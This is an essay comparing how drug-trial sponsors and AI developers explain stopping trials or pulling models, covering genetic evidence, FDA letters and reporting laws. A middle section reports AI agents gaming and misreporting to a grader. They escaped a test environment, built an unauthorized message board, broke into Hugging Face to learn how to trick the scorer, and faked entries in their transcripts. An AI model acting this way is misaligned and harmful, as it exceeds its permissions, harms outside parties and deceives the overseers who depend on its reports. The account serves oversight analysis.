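Razuvayevskaya and colleagues used genetic evidence, which sponsors can't edit. Most drugs act on a target, usually a protein made by a particular gene. If people with unusual versions of that gene have a higher or lower risk of a disease, a drug that acts on the protein is more likely to affect that disease. The researchers wanted to help companies choose better targets, but their results also bear on whether sponsors lie about their reasons for stopping trials.

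They trained a language model to sort the free-text entries, using about 3,100 stopped trials whose reasons Pak and colleagues had already sorted by hand and 447 more that the COVID-19 pandemic had stopped. They then tested it on 1,675 other entries that people had labelled. They measured accuracy with an F-score, which combines the share of entries in a category that the model finds with how often its labels are right. The model scored between 0.70 and 0.83 out of a possible 1, depending on whose labels they compared it with.

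The model then classified 28,561 stopped trials. For each kind of reason, the researchers compared how often the trials had genetic evidence linking the drug's target to the disease. They reported the difference as an odds ratio, where 1 means no difference and a value below 1 means less genetic support.

| Stopped trials | Odds ratio for genetic support |
|---|---|
| All | 0.73 |
| Stopped for lack of efficacy or futility | 0.61 |
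| The same, cancer only | 0.53 |
| The same, other diseases | 0.75 |
| Stopped because of COVID-19 | No association |

If 100 of every 1,000 trials in the comparison group had genetic support, an odds ratio of 0.61 would mean that about 63 of every 1,000 trials stopped for lack of efficacy had it. For all stopped trials, the odds ratio was 0.73, meaning the odds of genetic support were about a quarter lower, a smaller effect than the halving described in EMBL's summary of the study.

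Sponsors that said their drug didn't work had therefore tended to test drugs with weaker biological evidence behind them, as we would expect if they were mostly telling the truth. Mouse studies gave a similar result, with an odds ratio of 0.70 for efficacy stops when the researchers counted a target as supported if disabling the matching gene in mice produced something like the human disease.

Trials stopped for safety needed a different test, because a drug can hit the right target and still do harm. Some genes rarely carry damaging variants in healthy populations, which suggests that damage to them is harmful. Trials of drugs aimed at the genes where such variants are rarest were 1.5 times as likely to stop for safety. The risk was 1.3 times as high when the target gene was active across many tissues, and lower than expected when its activity was concentrated in a few. Cancer trials account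 for much of this pattern, so it is less certain that stated safety reasons hold up as well for other diseases.

Trials that stopped for business or administrative reasons also had less genetic support than expected. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues describe the shortfall for these trials, and for those with enrolment or design problems, as "strong to moderate". Trials stopped by COVID-19, which interrupted good and bad drugs alike, showed no shortfall, so stopping early isn't by itself associated with weak genetic support. Business stops seem to happen more often with drugs that were less likely to work.

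This could mean that some sponsors write "business decision" when the drug has failed. It could also arise because a company short of money will probably cut its least promising drug first, perhaps before anyone has seen a result. In that case, the stated reason would be true and the registry would not be missing any finding from the trial. The genetic data can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers suspect that some trials stop because of a general lack of confidence in the drug, whatever reason the sponsor gives. They came to this view after finding an unexpected link with genetics among trials stopped for low enrolment.

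If every business stop were either as innocent as a COVID-19 stop or a concealed failure, the genetic data would give an estimate of the share concealed. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 innocent stops had genetic support, 63 in every 1,000 efficacy failures, and 85 in every 1,000 business stops. The concealed share would be

(100 − 85) / (100 − 63) = 41%

The figure of 85 is invented, and the assumption is wrong if companies honestly drop their weakest projects. In that case, 41% would be too high, possibly by a lot.

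This method also cannot show that a particular sponsor misstated its reason. In the example, at least 90% of trials in every group have no genetic support, so a reader can infer almost nothing from its absence in a single entry. Genetic evidence also predicts failure only partly, because a drug may fail for reasons unrelated to its target, such as poor delivery to the tissue that needs it.

### What the FDA wrote and what companies announced

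In the enrolment and genetic studies, the researchers could not see what the sponsor knew when it gave its reason. Peter Lurie and colleagues at the FDA could, because they had the agency's complete response letters, which were still confidential then. Their comparison of the letters with sponsors' public statements was published in the BMJ in 2015.

Researchers divided 61 letters from 2008 to 2013 into 687 statements about what was wrong with the applications, then searched the companies' press releases for each statement. The releases matched 93 of them, or 14%.

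| What the FDA told the company | Number | Found in the press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about efficacy | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters asking for a new trial of safety or efficacy | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

Companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and for another 13 the release contained none of the FDA's points. An investor relying on press releases would therefore have learned none of the agency's reasons in about two-fifths of the cases.

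The 14% figure makes companies look somewhat worse than they were, because it gives every statement equal weight. The average letter contained about 11 statements, so a company that announced the three most important would have scored only 27%, although its investors would have known most of what mattered. Companies were more forthcoming about the need for a new trial, which is probably what investors most want to know because it means years of delay. Leaving out a higher death rate among treated patients is much harder to excuse, and six of the seven companies did so.

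The study measured omissions, not lies, but a press release can mislead even when every sentence is accurate. It also covered refusals of finished applications, so the 14% can't be applied directly to stopped trials. It is still relevant because these companies had the reasons in writing and chose which to disclose, so they couldn't plead ignorance as the sponsor of a blinded trial can.

The FDA's own staff decided what counted as a match, and outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison until the agency published hundreds of the previously secret letters.

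### Two accounts of the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing agents, which are models that work on their own through many steps, on a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym. Some of the agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later gave the incident as one of its reasons for pausing training.

OpenAI (2026) gave its first explanation in a post on 21 July, the day it admitted responsibility. It said the models had broken in "to obtain test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database" and were "hyperfocused on finding a solution". OpenAI called these findings preliminary and updated the post twice over the next week without changing the stated motive.

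On 26 August, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gave a different explanation. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had read the agents' messages and written reasoning. Within hours of making contact with one another, the agents had found a way to generate the flag for any task, but they wrongly believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got it. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it.

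If the agents were only trying to get the answers, OpenAI could remove much of the incentive by keeping answers out of reach. But an agent that already has the answer and still breaks into another company to deceive its examiner has a more general problem, which could appear in any graded task.

OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the same day. It still describes looking up solutions online as "a primary driver" of the incident, but adds that in many cases, beliefs about the grader led agents to continue attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct flag. OpenAI had seen METR's drafts before publishing the post, which neither disputes METR's finding nor says that the July explanation was incomplete.

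| Point | OpenAI | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | Test solutions (July), then solutions and the grader (August) | Mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
| Models involved | Mostly an internal research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol | The same, at roughly 95% and 5% |
| Coordination | Agents built an unauthorized message board | The same, with about 1,200 agents on it and 700 in the attack |
| Role of very hard tasks | 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were ones its models had never solved | Agents with impossible tasks usually started the search for ways to cheat |
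| The check that agents feared | It did not exist in OpenAI's version of the test | The same |
| Concealment | Not among the four patterns of misbehaviour it identifies | Faked entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, all of them small tests |
| Missed warnings | An internal team saw signs in late May | Outside the investigation's scope |

OpenAI's July explanation had some basis. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by a Redwood researcher, lists finding solutions to particular tasks among the agents' other reasons for joining in. OpenAI seems to have presented a motive that some agents had as the main one, before it had fully studied the evidence. It had good reason to publish quickly, because Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in five days earlier. With a form that distinguished initial from final reports,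 readers would have known to expect a revision.

METR's account, like the other, relies heavily on what the agents wrote about their own reasoning. That writing is itself a stated reason and may not give the real cause of what they did.

METR was also unable to check the claims most important to OpenAI's reputation. OpenAI wrote that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face, but METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded this reassuring and convenient claim. OpenAI's admission that staff had seen warning signs in May is easier to believe, because companies seldom invent facts that embarrass them. Even so, the blog post says that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report released with it says "could have" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on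 rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

Forlini noted that OpenAI's technical report left out the prompt OpenAI had given the agents, and that the company did not respond when she asked about this. METR's outside report did not print the prompt either, but it described the instructions, which allowed only one intended method for each task and warned that an agent using any other would fail. This may help explain why agents with a correct flag still thought they had to hide how they had got it.

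### Access to the full record

METR's investigation shows how much a conclusion can depend on which evidence is chosen. On their first visit to OpenAI, at the end of July, the investigators received about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They also received a full copy of the message board.

The investigators used the copy to test whether the transcripts were complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered about 30% of the relevant activity.

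OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search they understood. When they repeated the test, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of nearly all the others. They learned only on this last visit that agents had faked entries in their own transcripts. Greenblatt wrote that the investigators' understanding of what the agents were trying to do had "shifted greatly" (quoted in Jackson and Ford, 2026, *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*).

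If the investigators had published after their first visit, they could have been honest and still missed important parts of the story, though they did warn in their early drafts that the data might be incomplete. Anyone checking a company's stated reason would benefit from the same safeguard, a random sample of records that the company has not filtered.

The investigators could not question or rerun the internal model responsible for most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. OpenAI also set the period they could examine, which excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems.

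### Independence and the right to publish

METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000, because three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days. The researchers warned that this reliance on AI could weaken their findings (Perrigo, 2026, *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*).

GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did most of the reading. METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying. In one case it failed to state explicitly that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Using another company's model for some of the work would have been a useful check, though OpenAI might have hesitated to send its transcripts to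 a competitor.

The need to be invited back also threatened the investigators' independence. METR admitted that it had considered whether a harsh report would discourage companies from calling in outsiders, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. Jackson and Ford objected that OpenAI had chosen the investigators and decided what they saw, despite having so much at stake. If an outside body appointed the investigators, they would no longer depend on the company for their next job, which would remove part of this problem.

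OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while METR's private version had more than 100. But METR had secured two protections: OpenAI agreed at the start that METR could describe the terms of the investigation, and the report opens with a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without readers being told. METR, which had seen the removed material, wrote that OpenAI had not.

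A reviewer with access to the full trial file could certify that a sponsor's public reason leaves out nothing important, without revealing any trade secrets. Such a statement takes almost no effort to make and would work as well for drugs as for AI models.

Four groups began assessing OpenAI from inside the company in November 2026, under terms that include procedures for agreeing on the scope of the work and settling disputes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

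According to The Decoder, METR proposes that AI companies systematically log incidents of misbehaviour and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. If a developer later dropped a model and cited "strategic priorities", investigators could check the log for another reason.

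## What reporting laws have changed, and how companies respond to them

Since 2017, American law has required many sponsors to explain why they stopped a trial. The European Union and the UK impose similar duties, and the first laws on advanced AI began to apply in 2025 and 2026. Each side of the debate predicted how companies would respond, but evidence of how they have responded is patchy for trials and very thin for AI.

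### What trial sponsors must say

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 made sponsors register many trials and post their results, but it didn't list the reason for stopping a trial among the required items. A federal regulation added that requirement for trials started since January 2017. Under eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), a sponsor has 30 days to update the registry when a trial's status changes. If the trial has stopped, NIH's *Changes from Current Practice* (2016) specifies that the reason is due with that update, so a sponsor can't leave it for the annual review of the record. The registry also keeps old versions of each record public, which makes it hard to change a reason unnoticed.

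The regulation exempts phase 1 trials, the earliest tests of a drug in people, although many drugs fail at that stage. It also counts a trial as started only when the first participant enrols. A withdrawn trial ends before anyone enrols, so on a literal reading its sponsor may not have to explain why, even though the regulation lists "withdrawn" among the statuses that require an explanation.

Entries must not be "false or misleading in any particular". A sponsor that breaks the rules risks prosecution, the loss of federal grants, and civil penalties that Clinical Leader's *FDA Nudges Sponsors To Disclose Clinical Trial Results* (2026) puts at up to $10,000 a day. But "business decision" is a valid entry if the reasons were commercial.

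The EU asks for more under *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), which began to apply in January 2022. Its rules for early stops depend on whether the trial's balance of benefit and risk has changed. If it has, Article 38 requires the sponsor to notify each EU country involved without undue delay, and within 15 days at most, and to give its reasons and its plans for following up the participants. If the balance hasn't changed, Article 37 still requires reasons, but follow-up plans only "when appropriate". A trial that stays paused for two years counts as ended.

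European law already contains something like the proposed reporting form's compulsory question about findings, because the sponsor has to choose which article a halt falls under. After an Article 38 halt, the sponsor needs the authorities' approval to restart, but after an Article 37 halt it only has to tell them within 15 days of restarting. A sponsor that hopes to resume quickly therefore has a reason to decide that the benefit-risk balance is unchanged. Nobody appears to have checked sponsors' choices against their data.

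British sponsors report early terminations to officials, which is close to the confidential reporting that opponents of a public duty prefer. Regulation 27, *Conclusion of clinical trial*, gave them 15 days to notify the regulator and the ethics committee in writing that a trial had ended early. Clinical Trials Toolkit's *Early Termination* says they should also briefly explain the reasons and describe any follow-up. Amended regulations took effect on 28 April 2026, and Clinical Trials Toolkit's *Routemap* still gave the 15-day deadline in May.

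| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sponsor gives | A brief reason | Reasons, and in effect whether the benefit-risk balance changed | A brief reason and any follow-up measures |
| Who receives it | The public, through the registry | National authorities, through a database that is public by default | The regulator and the ethics committee |
| Deadline | 30 days | 15 days | 15 days |
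| Penalty | Fines, prosecution, loss of federal grants | Set by each country | Some breaches are criminal offences |

### Enforcement without fines

To enforce the American rules, the FDA first sends the sponsor a Pre-Notice of Noncompliance, asking it to correct the problem voluntarily. If that fails, the FDA can issue a formal notice, and it may fine a sponsor that still does nothing for 30 days.

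By April 2026, the FDA had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*. None had led to a civil penalty, Columbia Gorge News reported. The column for fine amounts is empty in the FDA's list of formal notices, *ClinicalTrials.gov*. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that the drug companies Duchesnay and Addex received noncompliance letters in October.

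Violations seem to be far more common than notices. An internal FDA analysis (2026) found that 29.6% of the studies very likely to be covered had no results in the registry, and that March the agency sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials. Eight formal notices in five years is fewer than three per thousand of those trials.

The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to do more. The agency agreed to publish its pre-notices on a dashboard but declined to impose fines, citing its discretion, according to Pink Sheet's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

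A formal notice may still hurt its recipient. Columbia University's *Update and reminders for clinical trial registration and results reporting* describes the first one that the FDA sent to an individual researcher at an academic institution. The missing results appeared the day after the notice, but the trial's record will permanently carry a searchable mark of the violation. That mark could matter more to a university or drug company than a modest fine, but there is little chance of getting a notice.

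The FDA's public warnings have focused on missing results. There is no sign that it has penalized a sponsor for leaving the reason for stopping a trial blank, or for giving a vague or false one. The agency hasn't yet fined anyone for withholding a whole trial's results, so its first fine is unlikely to be for a vague stop reason.

### German and Californian hospitals

Yerunkar and colleagues provide an apparent test of the American duty. Of the 367 terminated trials they studied, Californian university hospitals ran 150 and German ones ran 217. Sponsors had filled in the reason for 96% of the Californian trials and 86% of the German ones.

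The dates rule out the 2017 regulation as the explanation. The Californian trials ended between 2014 and 2017 and the German ones between 2009 and 2017, and in each group at least half had run for more than two years. Nearly all of them must therefore have begun before January 2017, when sponsors in both groups could still leave the field blank.

The German group also goes back to 2009, when the field was only two years old, and Yerunkar and colleagues warn against comparing the groups directly. Californian staff may have been more familiar with an American website, and some German trials had a second record in the EU's register, where the sponsor could have given a reason.

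The same study's figures on the reporting of results give a better hint about the effect of law, because throughout the period American law required results to be reported for many trials.

| Terminated trials | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for stopping given | 96% | 86% |
| Results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov | 62% | 9% |
| Results published in a journal | 32% | 32% |

Hospitals in both places published in journals, which the American law doesn't require, equally often. They differed mainly in how often they posted results in the registry that the law covers. Counting results in the EU's own register raises the German figure only to 29%. The warning about different years applies here too, but the difference in years alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 9% and 62%. The American duty to post results probably made a difference, even though the FDA has fined nobody. That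 duty is much more specific than the duty to give a reason, and an empty results table is easy to spot.

### Before and after 2017

The best available figures over time come from Clinical Trials Arena's analysis of drug trials in GlobalData's database. Sponsors gave no specific reason for 24.1% of the trials terminated from 2010 to 2021, but for only 8.7% of those terminated in 2021.

The share had been falling steadily over the whole period, including the years before the 2017 regulation, so the decline is not clear evidence that the regulation worked. Industry figures interviewed by the magazine offered other explanations, including that sponsors became more open during the pandemic and that more drug companies had gone public and so had to tell investors about discontinued trials. Academic institutions accounted for about 70% of the unexplained terminations, which one interviewee attributed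 to poor data entry.

A proper test would compare trials that started shortly before January 2017 with trials that started shortly after, and would do so separately for trials the regulation covers and trials it exempts, such as those in phase 1. Suppose, with invented figures, that blank entries fell from 12% to 5% among covered trials and from 14% to 11% among exempt ones. The exempt trials show what would probably have happened anyway, so the effect of the regulation would be

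(12 − 5) − (14 − 11) = 4 percentage points

A study that counts blank entries should also count vague ones, because sponsors may have just replaced blanks with "business decision". All the necessary records are public, including old versions, but no such study seems to have been published.

In China, sponsors must register drug trials on a national platform before enrolling anyone, and the drug regulator is responsible for the validity of the data. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* found that only five of 312 discontinued trials (1.6%) had no reason listed. The most common reason, at 26.9%, was a commercial or strategic decision. Among the company-funded antibody trials that Sharma and colleagues counted, 11% had missing or unclear reasons and 29% listed business decisions. The drugs and registries differ, so the comparison is loose, but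 it suggests that a strictly run registry can nearly eliminate blank entries without making business reasons much less common.

The Chinese figures are more encouraging for trials that had enrolled participants, which were fewer than half of the 312. Development strategy, mostly commercial, accounted for 19% of the reasons given for these trials, compared with 40% for trials without participants. Reasons to do with the drug itself accounted for 46%, compared with 16%. This may be because trials with participants produce findings to cite, but it at least shows that companies don't always give business reasons.

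### What AI developers must report

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since August 2026. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

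A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines for the first report. The deadline is two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harms. The code also requires developers to hold back or withdraw a model whose risks are unacceptable. But a model's safety report is due only when the developer puts the model on the market, so a cancelled model doesn't need one.

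The Act contains the beginnings of a register of large models. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than a set amount of computing power in training. If the developer later dropped the model, the Commission could notice that it was never released and ask why, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish the answer.

The EU AI Act's closest equivalent to a disclosure rule for withdrawn models covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A provider that withdraws one of these systems because it breaks the Act's rules must tell its customers. If the system poses a risk, the provider must also tell the authorities what was wrong and what it has done about it. In 2026 the EU moved to postpone most of the high-risk rules until at least December 2027. These rules don't generally apply to the model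 behind a chatbot.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones, must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The law recognizes four kinds of incident:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) that results in death or injury
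- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office must publish an anonymized summary every year, starting in January 2027. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use in-house, and those summaries might well mention a paused model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer.

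Two less prominent parts of SB 53 affect the reasons developers give for their decisions. A large developer that materially changes its published safety framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, but this duty does not cover pulling a model. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer can therefore choose whether to explain a pause, but it may be fined if the explanation misrepresents such a risk. The good-faith exception gives honest developers much of the protection that BIO wanted for drug sponsors.

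New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, after amendments that brought it close to California's law. Companies will have only 72 hours to file a report with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| Law | What triggers a report | Who sees it | Voluntary pullback without an incident |
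|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A serious incident | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Not covered |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services, then the public in an anonymized summary | Not covered, though a summary of in-house risks might mention it |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same as in California | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Not covered |

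None of these laws requires a government to explain why it ordered a stop, whereas the FDA must explain a clinical hold to the trial's sponsor.

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 show how much the reporting laws don't cover. OpenAI probably didn't have to report cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, because it found the model's faults before release and nobody was hurt. California's fourth category covers models that deceive their developer, but this one misled users. The September pause followed an agent's unauthorized questions to a public chatbot, which is far less serious than death, injury or catastrophe.

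The attack on Hugging Face is harder to classify. It injured nobody, so it wouldn't count as a loss of control under California's definition. But the faked transcript entries that METR found look like deception of the developer. The exemption for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply, because the agents were being tested on hacking ability. A developer's lawyers and a regulator's could easily disagree about whether the episode showed a "materially" greater catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgment first.

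### Relabelling

Critics expect companies to avoid a reporting duty by calling the event something else. Trial labels are loose enough to allow this. Among the German trials that Yerunkar and colleagues studied, 18 of the 217 labelled "terminated" had enrolled more people than planned. The Californian trials labelled "completed" had together enrolled only 83% of their target, so some of them must have fallen well short.

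A 2014 JAMA study by Kasenda and colleagues examined whether sponsors and investigators reported stopping a trial at all. It followed 1,017 randomized trials that six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved between 2000 and 2003. Investigators discontinued 253 of them, about a quarter, and the ethics committees learned of only 96 of these discontinuations (38%).

This is a poor record for confidential reporting, since an ethics committee is supposed to protect the participants. Some of it may reflect different definitions, because the team counted some trials as discontinued for recruiting less than 90% of their target, and the investigators may have thought those trials were finished. The trials are also old, and the study can't show whether a law led anyone to relabel a discontinued trial, because it didn't compare periods with and without such a law. It does show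 that investigators can fail in their duty to tell a committee without anybody noticing.

An AI developer could use softer words, calling a withdrawal a scheduled retirement, a cancelled release a delay, or a training pause a slowdown while it improves security. It might not need to name a rollback at all, because a chatbot's users often get whichever version the company picks, and a return to an older one can pass for a routine update. Developers and reporters already use such words loosely without any law to evade, as the conflicting reports about GPT-6.1 Astra showed.

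A law could reduce the problem by defining a pullback according to what happens to the model rather than what the developer calls it. For instance, a developer might have to explain why whenever customers lose access to a version before its announced retirement date, or whenever a training run stops for more than a week for any reason except a technical fault. Developers could still interpret "technical fault" too broadly.

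Researchers could also use the method of Kasenda and colleagues, who started from a list of approved trials and checked what happened to each one. This let them find trials that had stopped without anyone reporting it. For AI, the starting list could be the Commission's file of notified models, if the Commission were willing to share it or do the work itself.

### Boilerplate

Another fear is that a legal duty to give reasons leads to stock phrases. The Chinese trial registry is consistent with this, since nearly every entry has a reason and more than a quarter of the reasons are commercial. But showing that the law made American entries worse would require comparing their wording before and after 2017, and nobody seems to have done that.

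American rules on cyberattacks are an example of companies having to write disclosures under a deadline. Since December 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, has required public companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The report must describe the nature, scope, timing and likely effect of the incident on the company.

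Some companies responded by filing early and committing to little. In January 2024, Microsoft and Hewlett Packard Enterprise each used the new form to disclose that hackers had breached their email systems, while stating that the incident had not had a material effect. So many companies made similar filings that in May an SEC official, Erik Gerding, asked them to report such incidents under a different heading, because investors might otherwise not be able to tell which ones were serious.

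Companies disclosed the incidents, including some that the rule didn't require them to disclose, so a form meant for serious incidents came to hold a mixture of serious and less serious ones. Critics predict a different failure, in which companies hide incidents. A form for AI pullbacks could become mixed in the same way if developers tick "safety finding" for every precaution. A field for the severity of the finding would help.

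The SEC has also punished vague wording. In October 2024 it announced settlements with four technology companies over how they had described intrusions linked to the 2020 SolarWinds hack. It found that Check Point knew of an intrusion but described its risks in generic terms, and that Unisys described a kind of attack as hypothetical after suffering it twice. Unisys paid $4 million and the other three about $1 million each, without admitting or denying the findings.

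Those statements predate the 2023 rule, so they show that companies write boilerplate even without a specific duty to report, not that the rule caused it. They also show that a regulator can treat a generic statement as misleading when the company knows something definite. The FDA has a similar power over registry entries that are "misleading in any particular". It could argue that citing a "business decision" for stopping a trial is misleading when the sponsor has just seen liver injuries, but it doesn't appear to have tried.

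### Fewer stops

The most worrying prediction is that companies will stop trials less often if they must explain why. Clinical Trials Arena reports that the termination rate fell from 10.6% in 2010 to 4.7% in 2021, which fits the prediction, but this fall and the fall in unexplained terminations both began well before the 2017 regulation. The analysts credit better recruitment, helped by social media and technology that lets patients take part from home. Recent trials may also have had less time to be terminated, depending on how the analysts assigned trials to years.

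Relabelling would produce the same trend, because a sponsor that stops a trial early but calls it completed lowers the recorded termination rate. Researchers could distinguish relabelling from deterrence by checking whether completed trials increasingly fall short of their targets. No study seems to have tested for deterrence directly, which would require checking whether sponsors with a duty to explain stopped trials that turned out to be harmful later than sponsors without one.

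There is even less evidence for AI. In 2026, while SB 53 was in force, OpenAI paused staff access to one model, paused training twice and cancelled a release. The law doesn't require an explanation for any of these decisions, so they can't show how a duty to explain would affect them. But OpenAI kept making such decisions under intense public scrutiny, even after its earlier explanations had drawn criticism, so the drawbacks of explaining can't have been prohibitive for it that year.
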